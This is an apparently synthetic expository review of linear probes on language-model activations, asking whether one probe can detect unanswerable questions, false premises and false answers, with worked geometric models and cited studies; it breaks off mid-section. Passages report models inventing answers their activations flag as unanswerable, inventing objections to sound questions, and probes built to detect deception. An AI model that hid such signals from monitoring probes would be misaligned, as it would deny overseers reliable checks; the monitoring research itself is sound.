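# Whether One Probe Can Detect Several Conditions in a Language Model's Activations

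## Probes, and the three conditions they are asked to detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Training a probe does not change the model. Researchers have trained probes to detect questions that have no answer, false statements, wrong answers and questions that rest on a false premise. Each probe usually detects one of these conditions, and it is less clear whether one probe could detect several. The answer matters for understanding how models work and for monitoring them, since a model might have one general signal that something is wrong or a separate signal for each kind of problem.

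For example, a user might give a model a question along with a passage about American wildlife law. The passage mentions a 1929 act on migratory birds, a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and a 1940 act to protect the bald eagle.

- *When did the bald eagle act become law?* The passage supplies the answer, 1940.
- *What was the name of the 1937 treaty?* The passage does not give the name.
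- *Why did the 1937 treaty allow people to hunt gray whales?* It banned the hunt, so the question rests on a false premise.
- The model answers the bald eagle question with "1937". The question is sound and the answer is false.

The passage (shortened here) and the question about the treaty's name come from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018); the other items are additions. The unanswerable question, the false premise and the false answer would each need a warning. Could one detector detect all three?

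### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written $h$ below. The model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 vectors for each token, one from the input stage and one from each of 28 layers, and each vector contains 2,048 numbers. Most probes use just one vector, so whoever builds the probe has to pick a layer and a token.

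Probes usually read activations at the last token. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, explain that attention in these models runs only backwards, so the last token can draw on everything before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which positions hold the relevant information. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a true statement about Toronto. The model's verdict changed when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement with its full stop, or just before the verdict. They placed their probes at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.

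Researchers mostly choose a layer by trying several and keeping the best, and middle layers often do well. Bao and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between activations for true and false statements to the scatter within each group, and found that it peaked at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Two linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector $w$, which is a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression turns that sum into a probability:

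$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the condition and 0 if it does not. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of the sample. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this same loss to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Nothing in the recipe is particular to truth or answerability; the examples and their labels determine what the probe learns.

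The other common method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of the examples that have the condition ($\mu^+$) and of those that lack it ($\mu^-$), and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use this centred score.

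The two methods can find different directions in the same data. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The condition moves it along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, moves it along (1, 1). Each activation is then $y(1,0) + f(1,1)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 and $f$ varies between −2 and 2 regardless of $y$. The difference of means points along (1, 0), where the scores equal $y + f$, so the two groups overlap. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), where $f$ cancels out and the groups separate cleanly. This direction classifies the data better, but it is less accurate as a description of how the model represents the condition.

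Marks and Tegmark make this argument more generally and support it with an intervention. They added directions learned from statements about cities to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference-of-means direction moved the model 77% of the way towards treating those statements as true, and the logistic direction moved it 13%, although both classified the statements about equally well. A direction that separates two classes may therefore have little effect on the model's output, though the gap was small in the 70-billion-parameter model (58% against 55%).

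### Thresholds and AUROC

The user of a probe turns its scores into warnings by setting a threshold and flagging everything above it. For example, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses the threshold that comes closest to catching every positive case with no false alarms.

AUROC measures a probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

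This convenience becomes a drawback when one probe has to cover several conditions. A probe could reach 1.0 on both unanswerable questions and false premises while all its scores for one set lie above all its scores for the other, in which case no single threshold would work for both.

A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in anything, so Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. On held-out statements, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. Probes trained on activations from the model with its real weights reached 1.0, so the separation came from what the model had learned.

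### Answerability

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, by paying crowdworkers to write questions whose answers were not in a given paragraph. They added 53,775 of these to the answerable questions from an earlier version. Each new question had to be about the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For the treaty question, the tempting wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

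In this sense, answerability is a relation between a question and a passage. The 1937 treaty had a name, and a longer passage could have included it. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, object to SQuAD 2.0 because its questions become answerable when information is added. Their dataset, SelfAware, contains 1,032 questions with no determinate answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. They started from 2,858 candidates on sites such as Quora and kept those that three annotators all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27% depended on personal preference, 25% lacked a scientific consensus and 23% were philosophical. The rest were about an imagined future or had too many unspecified variables.

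A probe could do well on SQuAD 2.0 by detecting a mismatch between the question and the passage. It could not do this on SelfAware, which has no passages. Neither dataset labels whether a particular model can answer a question, which is a matter of answer correctness.

### Factuality

The word "factuality" also has two meanings. One is the truth of a statement, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Marks and Tegmark study this property, using statements such as the claim that Denver is in Vietnam. They explicitly exclude question answering, and assign no truth value to the question of what country Paris is in followed by "France".

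Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues label it by comparing each model's answer with a reference answer. The same trivia question can therefore be a positive example for one model and a negative one for another, while the statement about Denver has the same label for every model.

The two properties become similar once an answer has been written. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and found that they also worked on answers to questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions).

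Whether a statement is true can also depend on the text before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed claims such as "The children are wet" after a sentence about four children playing in water. The preceding sentence shifted the probes' output, as it should, but unrelated sentences often shifted it too. In the wildlife example, a probe's output on the answer "1937" may reflect the passage, what the model learned in training, or both.

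### Premise validity

A question has a false premise when something it takes for granted, which linguists call a presupposition, is untrue. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter contained a false presupposition. For example, one user asked how power plants store current, which they do not do.

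Annotators marked an assumption in a question as false if the most upvoted reply corrected it. This method keeps the questions natural, but some labels are debatable because many presuppositions are implicit. For example, someone who asks how martial artists punch a cement block without breaking a hand presumably assumes that the block is strong, but doesn't say so.

False premises and unanswerable questions overlap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier classifications would count the CREPE questions as unanswerable, but argue that a correction is a good answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) lists false premises as one type among the 800 unanswerable questions its annotators examined. SQuAD 2.0 contains similar questions but doesn't use the term "false premise". In a sample of 100 of its unanswerable questions, 20 relied on an antonym. In one example, the question is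 which extinction led to the rainforest's decline, but according to the paragraph, the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread.

The training data for a SQuAD 2.0 probe thus already includes questions whose premises a passage contradicts, labeled "unanswerable". If the probe later detects false premises in another dataset, part of that success may come from these examples rather than from a deeper similarity between the conditions. CREPE is a harder test in this respect because its premises are false about the world and no passage contradicts them.

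### Models that answered anyway

Research on answerability probes in large language models goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* by Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023). They asked whether a model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question still encodes that the question is unanswerable. For each of three models and three datasets, they trained a logistic probe on final-layer activations at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

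They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged, on a scale up to 100. On SQuAD 2.0, the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2 scored 46.3 when they judged it by its replies, because it usually tried to answer. The probe scored 90.4, so the activations contained information about answerability that the replies didn't reflect. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the replies improved to 92.3 and the probe's score was almost unchanged at 89.9.

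When positive cases are common, a probe can get a high F1 by flagging everything, so some of the results are weaker than they look. In the test set from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, 69% of the questions were unanswerable. Flagging every question would give an F1 of about 82, not far below the probe's 87.3. The classes were balanced on SQuAD 2.0, where flagging every question would give only 67, so the probe's result there is more convincing.

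Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the linear information about answerability from Flan-UL2's activations. The F1 of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model had been using some of that information. Later work builds on these findings. Lavi and colleagues look for a single unanswerability direction, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compares unanswerable questions with right and wrong answers in the same models.

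### When each condition can be read

Models process text from left to right, so a probe's position limits what it can detect.

| Condition | What the label describes | Where the text first settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability, "not in this passage" | A question and a passage | End of the prompt |
| Answerability, "no determinate answer exists" | A question | End of the question |
| Premise validity | A question | End of the question |
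| Statement truth | A claim, sometimes with its context | End of the claim |
| Answer correctness | A model's answer to a question | End of the answer; before that, only a forecast is possible |

A probe for answer correctness can read the model's activations before or after the answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model generates its answer from detection after the model has processed it. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) takes both readings of every response, because the first tests whether the activations already contain a sign of a coming error and the second tests whether the finished answer leaves a trace of unfaithfulness.

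A probe can forecast whether a model will answer correctly, but only on some kinds of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on trivia questions, using the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had produced anything. The resulting direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but it failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. One plausible reason is that the outcome of a calculation depends on steps the model has yet to take.

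A late probe also requires choosing a token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) locates the exact words that give the answer within a longer response and reads the activations at and next to those words. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends whether the probe reads the final token, the token before the exact answer or the last token of the exact answer. But *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the final token often carries noise from repetition and drift, and that the exact answer is hard to locate without already knowing the right one, so it uses the end of the first sentence instead.

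Two papers report opposite effects of waiting for more of the answer, but their set-ups differ enough to explain this. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was highest before the first output token, at 0.630, and fell to 0.601 four tokens later. In *DRIFT* (2026), detection for the same model improved by 4.9 AUROC points as the detector received more of the answer. *Detection Without Correction* reads one early position at a time, while the detector in *DRIFT* accumulates tokens over long, reasoned answers, where the decisive step may come late.

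For a single probe at a single position, the end of the question is a natural place to detect a missing answer or a false premise, but a poor place to detect a false answer. Suppose the model picks its words with some randomness and answers the bald eagle question with "1940" on one run and "1937" on the next. The activation at the end of the question is identical in both runs, so a probe there must give the right and the wrong answer the same score.

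At the end of the answer, the probe has more information, but the labels for the question and the answer can disagree. For example, when asked why the treaty allowed the hunting of gray whales, a good model replies that it did not. The answer is correct even though the question's premise is false. Whether a probe with one output should fire depends on whether it is meant to flag the question or the reply, and someone has to decide this before labelling any training data.

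Token position also complicates comparisons between studies. If one team reads answerability at the end of the prompt and another reads statement truth at a full stop, the directions they find may differ because the tokens differ, even if the model represents the two conditions in the same way. A fair comparison must use the same position throughout, as Wagner does by reading every case at the final token of the prompt.

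## Three meanings of one probe for several conditions

Suppose a team has chosen a layer and a token and wants one probe to detect unanswerable questions, false premises and false answers. Success could mean three different things.

- A pooled probe detects all three conditions. It has one score, which is high when any of them is present.
- A multi-output probe detects all three and tells them apart. It reads the same activation but has a separate output for each condition.
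- The conditions share a direction. A probe trained on one of them, such as unanswerable questions, also detects the other two, although its training data contained no examples of them.

The list goes from the weakest claim about the model to the strongest. A pooled probe requires only that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers is higher than normal under every condition. A multi-output probe also requires that the conditions change the activation in different ways. A shared direction would mean that the model represents the conditions partly in the same way.

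Each claim needs its own evidence. For a pooled probe, a team should report held-out scores for each condition separately and check that one threshold works for all of them. For a multi-output probe, it should report how often each output fires on each condition, including conditions that output isn't meant to detect. For a shared direction, it has to leave a condition out of training and then test on it. Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brain recordings. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and then tested on blue ones.

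It is tempting to infer a shared direction from a good pooled probe. A small geometric model shows why the inference fails.

### A pooled probe with nothing shared

We place the average activation of normal cases at the origin. Each of $K$ conditions shifts the average by a distance $\delta$ along its own unit vector $u_k$, and every pair of these vectors has the same cosine $\rho$. The vectors are orthogonal when $\rho$ is 0 and identical when it is 1. Individual activations scatter around their averages with isotropic Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

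Now score the activations along a unit vector $w$. Normal cases average 0, cases with condition $k$ average $\delta(w \cdot u_k)$, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the averages is the separation, $d$. Subtracting a random normal case's score from that of a random case with the condition gives a difference with mean $d$ and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

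where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A difference-of-means probe trained on equal numbers of each condition points along the sum $s = u_1 + \dots + u_K$. Each $u_k$ has a dot product of $1 + (K-1)\rho$ with this sum, and the squared length of the sum is $K(1 + (K-1)\rho)$. Dividing the first by the length and multiplying by $\delta$ gives the pooled probe's separation for every condition. A probe trained on one condition points along that condition's vector, so its separation for another condition is simpler:

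$$d_{\text{pooled}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}, \qquad d_{\text{transfer}} = \delta\rho$$

No other direction gives all $K$ conditions a larger separation than the sum does. A multi-output probe instead has to tell two conditions apart. Their averages are $\delta\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ apart, so the best possible AUROC is $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{1-\rho})$.

The table shows the results for three conditions and $\delta = 3$. A dedicated probe, which is trained and tested on the same condition, has an AUROC of 0.98 throughout.

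| Cosine $\rho$ | Pooled probe, each condition | Trained on one condition, tested on another | Telling two conditions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

At $\rho = 0$, the pooled probe scores 0.89 on every condition, while a probe trained on one condition performs at chance on the others. The pooled probe is the sum of three unrelated detectors. It loses some accuracy because it picks up noise from all three directions when only one carries the signal. This loss almost disappears with stronger signals, so a pooled probe can score nearly perfectly even when the conditions share no structure. At $\delta = 6$ and $\rho = 0$, the pooled probe scores 0.99, while a probe trained on one condition still scores 0.50 on the others.

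The same holds under much looser assumptions. A single direction separates every condition positively unless a weighted sum of the shifts, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, equals zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three or four shifts will rarely cancel like that.

The table also shows a tradeoff between a shared direction and a multi-output probe. At $\rho = 1$ transfer is perfect, but the activations contain no information about which condition is present. At $\rho = 0.6$ transfer and identifying the condition both work well, so evidence for a shared direction doesn't rule out a probe that can tell the conditions apart.

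Adding conditions makes the pooled probe's AUROC a little more informative. With $\delta = 3$, it falls to 0.75 for ten unrelated conditions. If the conditions have a cosine of 0.3, it never falls below 0.88, however many there are. An AUROC that stays high as conditions are added is therefore weak evidence that the conditions share something, but only if the separations are small enough that unrelated conditions would lower it noticeably.

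### How averages hide a failure

The pooled probe weights the conditions equally only because the training set contains equally many examples of each. Suppose instead that 80% of the positive examples are unanswerable questions, 10% are false premises and 10% are false answers, again with $\delta = 3$ and $\rho = 0$. The difference of means then points mostly along the direction for unanswerable questions. The probe's AUROC is 0.98 on unanswerable questions and 0.60 on each of the other two conditions.

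If the test set has the same mixture, the overall AUROC is 0.91, higher than the balanced probe's 0.89, although the probe now barely detects two of its three conditions. A single overall AUROC is therefore poor evidence even for the pooled claim.

### What published comparisons measured

Some results that seem to conflict are about different claims. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of specialised probes, because the researchers chose each one by its result on the same dataset used to score it.

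All these probes were trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and none were trained on the ten test datasets. The result is therefore about transfer and leaves open how well a single probe trained on all ten datasets would do. Separate probes trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained jointly on many truth domains worked on all of them, even where transfer between two domains failed.

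Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, come closest to testing the pooled formula on real activations. They trained probes for answer correctness in Qwen2.5-7B on seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. Both performed slightly worse than the separate probes did on their own datasets.

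The success of the summed probe is evidence that the directions don't strongly oppose each other, but it can't distinguish orthogonal directions from partly shared ones. The researchers argue that it confirms the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added. That is true only of directions that point against each other, and a positive cosine makes the sum work better. The paper's better evidence for near-orthogonality is the cosines themselves, most of which were below 0.5.

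For seven orthogonal conditions with $\delta = 3$, the formula predicts a fall from 0.98 to 0.79, which is larger than the slight shortfall observed. The observed loss may be smaller because a direction learned on mathematics carries little noise when the model answers trivia, so adding it to the probe barely reduces performance. In that case, the assumption of isotropic noise is wrong.

### When noise differs between directions

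Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the truthfulness data of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, the activations have 8,192 dimensions, but the effective number is below 100. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the separation for noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a shift vector $\Delta$:

$$d(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

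The AUROC is still $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, provided that the scores in each class are Gaussian. The best direction is now $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$.

A two-dimensional example shows how much correlated noise can affect whether a probe for one condition detects another. One condition shifts the activation by 3 along (1, 0) and another shifts it by 3 along (0, 1), so the cosine between the shifts is 0. The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, and the two coordinates have a correlation of −0.5. The best probe for the first condition points along (1, 0.5), because the second coordinate helps cancel noise in the first. This probe detects the second condition with an AUROC of 0.89. If the correlation is +0.5, the best probe for the first condition points along (1, −0.5), and its AUROC on the second is 0.11. A difference-of-means probe for the first condition has an AUROC of 0.50 on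 the second in both cases.

Two conditions with perpendicular shifts can therefore show strong transfer, strong reversed transfer or none, depending on the noise and the type of probe. If all the groups have the same noise covariance, the formulas for $K$ conditions still hold for the best linear probes, provided we rescale the space to make the noise isotropic and compute $\delta$ and $\rho$ in the rescaled space.

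The ordinary cosine between two probes gives every dimension equal weight, while the Mahalanobis cosine weights the dimensions by how much the test data vary along them. In the truthfulness data, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC and the ordinary cosine for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found corresponding figures of 94% and 6% across a set of general language benchmarks. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two conditions are separate.

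High transfer is also imperfect evidence of a shared code. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports that training a classifier in one context and testing it in another can produce false positives. In the geometric model, even a slight overlap between the two directions can produce above-chance transfer. With $\delta = 6$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the directions are almost perpendicular, yet transfer has an AUROC of 0.66, which a few hundred test cases would easily distinguish from 0.5.

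A more useful comparison is with the dedicated probe for the tested condition. Under the assumptions above, the ratio of the two separations estimates the cosine:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{transfer AUROC})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{dedicated AUROC})}$$

A transfer AUROC of 0.74 and a dedicated AUROC of 0.98 give a cosine of about 0.3. Without the dedicated score, the 0.74 could come from closely aligned conditions that are both hard to detect or from nearly unrelated conditions that are both easy to detect.

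### Opposed directions

When the cosine is negative, a probe trained on one condition scores below 0.5 on another, meaning it ranks the cases the wrong way round. This differs from failing to detect the condition because the scores still carry information, which reversing their sign would recover.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements about which country a city is in ranked the negated statements backwards, with separations of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus (AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16). Probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the models did encode whether those statements were true. Laubrock attributes the reversal to the simple-statement probes having learned whether the city and the country belong together, while ignoring the word "not".

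Mildly opposed directions are enough to produce a reversal this strong. The dedicated probes were at the ceiling of the measure, a separation of 4.54, so the ratio above gives a negative cosine with a magnitude of at most about 0.3. A pooled probe can still work well when transfer is reversed. For example, if $\delta = 4.5$ and $\rho = -0.3$ for two conditions, each single-condition probe has an AUROC of 0.17 on the other condition, but a pooled probe reaches 0.97 on both.

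In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe truth this way, with one direction for affirmative statements, $t_A$, and another for negated ones, $t_N$. They then re-express the two as a general truth direction and a polarity direction, whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the general direction from the sum $t_A + t_N$ and the polarity direction from the difference $t_A - t_N$. The general direction is a pooled direction in the sense used here. It exists as long as $t_A$ and $t_N$ do not cancel, even if they are not similar.

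Opposition between conditions is a bigger problem for a linear pooled probe when there are more of them. The pairwise cosines of three unit vectors cannot all be below −0.5. If they are all exactly −0.5, the vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and sum to zero. Any direction that scores one of them positively then scores at least one other negatively, so no linear pooled probe can detect all three. A multi-output probe still could, because the three are easy to tell apart.

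The angle between the directions for two conditions can also change with training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example dialogues, Laubrock's simple-statement probes ranked the negated statements correctly, with separations of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. This fits Bao and colleagues' hypothesis that generalisation across negation depends more on the model than on the probe. A finding about shared directions in one version of a model may not hold in another.

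Some opposition comes from the labels instead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, then labelled true statements as the lies because they violated the instruction. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, a reversal caused partly by the labelling rule. A team should check that "positive" means the same thing in both datasets before drawing conclusions from a negative cosine.

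### Two conditions at once

Real inputs can have more than one problem. A model might be asked why the 1937 treaty allowed people to hunt gray whales and reply that the whales were plentiful. The question has a false premise, and the answer is also false.

The simplest assumption is that when two conditions are present together, their shifts add up and the pooled score doubles. With a probe for three unrelated conditions and $\delta = 3$, the separation rises from 1.73 to 3.46 and the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99. The probe is then more likely to fire, which is useful for an alarm. But a score of 3.46 could equally come from one condition with an unusually large shift, so a high score doesn't show how many conditions are present.

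If the two directions oppose each other, an input with both conditions can look more normal than an input with one. With a cosine of −0.5, the second condition halves the dedicated probe's separation for the first, and the probe's AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.86. With a cosine of −1 and shifts of equal size, the two shifts cancel exactly.

Negation gives a reason to doubt that shifts add up. If falsity and negation each contributed a fixed shift, the difference between true and false statements would be the same with and without "not", and Laubrock's probes would not have reversed. Instead, the effect of one property depended on the other. A false premise may likewise change how the model represents a false answer, which would need to be measured. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a suitable design, in which every fact appears in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false,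 negated and true, and negated and false. The equivalent for two conditions would include inputs with neither condition, with each one alone, and with both.

Overlap between conditions also restricts the design of a multi-output probe. A common type of classifier assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across the categories, so it can't give both "false premise" and "false answer" a probability above one half. A probe with a separate yes-or-no output for each condition can, but each training example must then be labeled with every condition present.

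### Which condition fired

A pooled probe reduces the activation to one number. In the symmetric model above, each condition produces the same distribution of scores, so the score contains no information about which condition is present. If the conditions shifted the score by different amounts, the score would give a rough hint, but a strong case of one condition could still score the same as a weak case of another. The activation itself may well contain the information needed to tell the conditions apart, but the pooled probe discards it.

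*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a detector that learns to separate correct answers from all other replies, including both hallucinations and refusals to answer. Because the detector's score does not distinguish hallucinations from refusals, the researchers had to search the replies for phrases such as "don't know" and "cannot" to check that refusals did not dominate the category. This search overestimated refusals, because such phrases also appear in ordinary reasoning.

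A multi-output probe can still serve as a general alarm if it fires whenever its highest output passes a threshold. For three unrelated conditions with $\delta = 3$, this rule has an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.89 for the pooled probe, because the outputs for absent conditions add less noise to a maximum than to a sum. The threshold needs adjusting because false alarms accumulate across outputs. If each output alone raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs and the outputs are independent, about 14% of normal inputs will set off at least one. *The Integration of Color-Selective Mechanisms in Symmetry Detection* describes the same effect in models of human vision, where a system with more channels has more chances of crossing the threshold at random.

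Attribution matters most when the conditions call for different responses, because a correction given in the wrong place is a new error. The model should correct a false premise, say so when the passage doesn't answer the question, and try again or check a source when its answer is false.

Wagner measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. When the prompt told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. For example, it objected to one sound question by asserting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Wagner then used a probe trained on other CREPE questions to decide which 35% of questions would get the challenging prompt. With the probe, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Choosing the same share at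 random gave 26% and 20%.

The probe missed more false premises than the blanket instruction did, but the challenges it triggered were much more often justified. The probe could select which questions to challenge because its score was specific to false premises. A pooled probe would also have sent unanswerable questions with sound premises to the challenging prompt, and the model had already invented objections to sound questions.

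## The case for one shared direction

A probe often works on the dataset it was trained on but fails on others. Researchers who argue for a shared direction attribute this to the training data. In their view, the model has an abstract signal for a condition, such as a question having no answer. But the answerable and unanswerable questions in any one dataset also differ in topic, wording and length, and a probe with thousands of weights learns these differences along with the signal. On new data these differences change, so the probe fails even though the signal is still there.

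If this is right, a probe should do better on unfamiliar datasets when it is trained on more varied data, or with a method that makes it less likely to fit coincidental patterns in the training data. Researchers have tried both approaches.

### Training on many datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the training data for probes of answer correctness. They first reproduced the failure to generalize across datasets. A logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, correctly classified 82% of that dataset's held-out answers but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

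They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, each with correct and incorrect answers. They trained probes on 41 of them and tested the probes on the other eight, which covered three types of task absent from training: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight. The baseline is the better of two methods that need no probe, which are asking the model whether an answer is right and using the probability the model assigns to that answer.

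| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 70.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 72.2% | 64.3% |

The averages cover a wide range of scores. The difference-of-means probe for Llama-2-7B-chat scored 83% on science questions and 59% on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers gave an average of 78%, so the probes recovered only part of the available information. But when Liu and colleagues applied the original logistic probe to the fine-tuned model's activations, without retraining it, its accuracy rose to 75%, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a distinction the model already made.

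The probe's accuracy generally rose as the researchers added types of task, but ten examples from each of the 41 datasets (410 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each.

The geometric model from the previous section shows why this would happen if the datasets' directions overlap. Suppose that a difference-of-means probe learns from $n$ datasets whose directions have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, and that we test it on a new dataset whose direction has the same cosine with all of them. Its separation on the new dataset is

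$$d_{\text{unseen}} = \delta\rho\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\delta = 3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a probe trained on one dataset has an AUROC of 0.66 on the new dataset. Training on ten datasets raises this to 0.79, and training on 41 raises it to 0.82. Each dataset's peculiarities point in a different direction, so averaging over many datasets shrinks them and leaves the direction the datasets share. Extra examples from the same dataset only make the estimate of that dataset's direction more precise. If $\rho$ is 0, the AUROC stays at 0.50 however many datasets the probe is trained on.

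The improvement on unseen tasks is therefore evidence that the directions for correctness overlap, but the overlap could be slight. With a cosine of 0.2, even an unlimited variety of training tasks would raise the AUROC only to 0.83, compared with 0.98 for a dedicated probe. The improvement could also occur because a larger collection of training tasks is more likely to include one that resembles the test task.

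The "hyperplane" in the title is the boundary between answers the probe classifies as correct and incorrect. Liu and colleagues selected the most informative attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) from across the model and joined their outputs into one long vector, so the hyperplane doesn't correspond to one direction at one layer. Probes that read ordinary layer activations scored at least three points lower. The result supports one linear rule for correctness that uses inputs from many places in the model.

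Later work has narrowed the claim. The correctness direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia failed on mathematics, and other tests also found failures of transfer between tasks. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence as showing partial generalisation across tasks and domains.

A more basic limit is that the 49 datasets cover different tasks but are all labeled for one condition, whether an answer is correct. A probe could detect wrong answers in every task and still miss an unanswerable question or a false premise.

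### A direction chosen by its effect on the reply

Lavi and colleagues looked for a shared direction for unanswerability. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT a passage and a question, and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They then found a direction in four steps.

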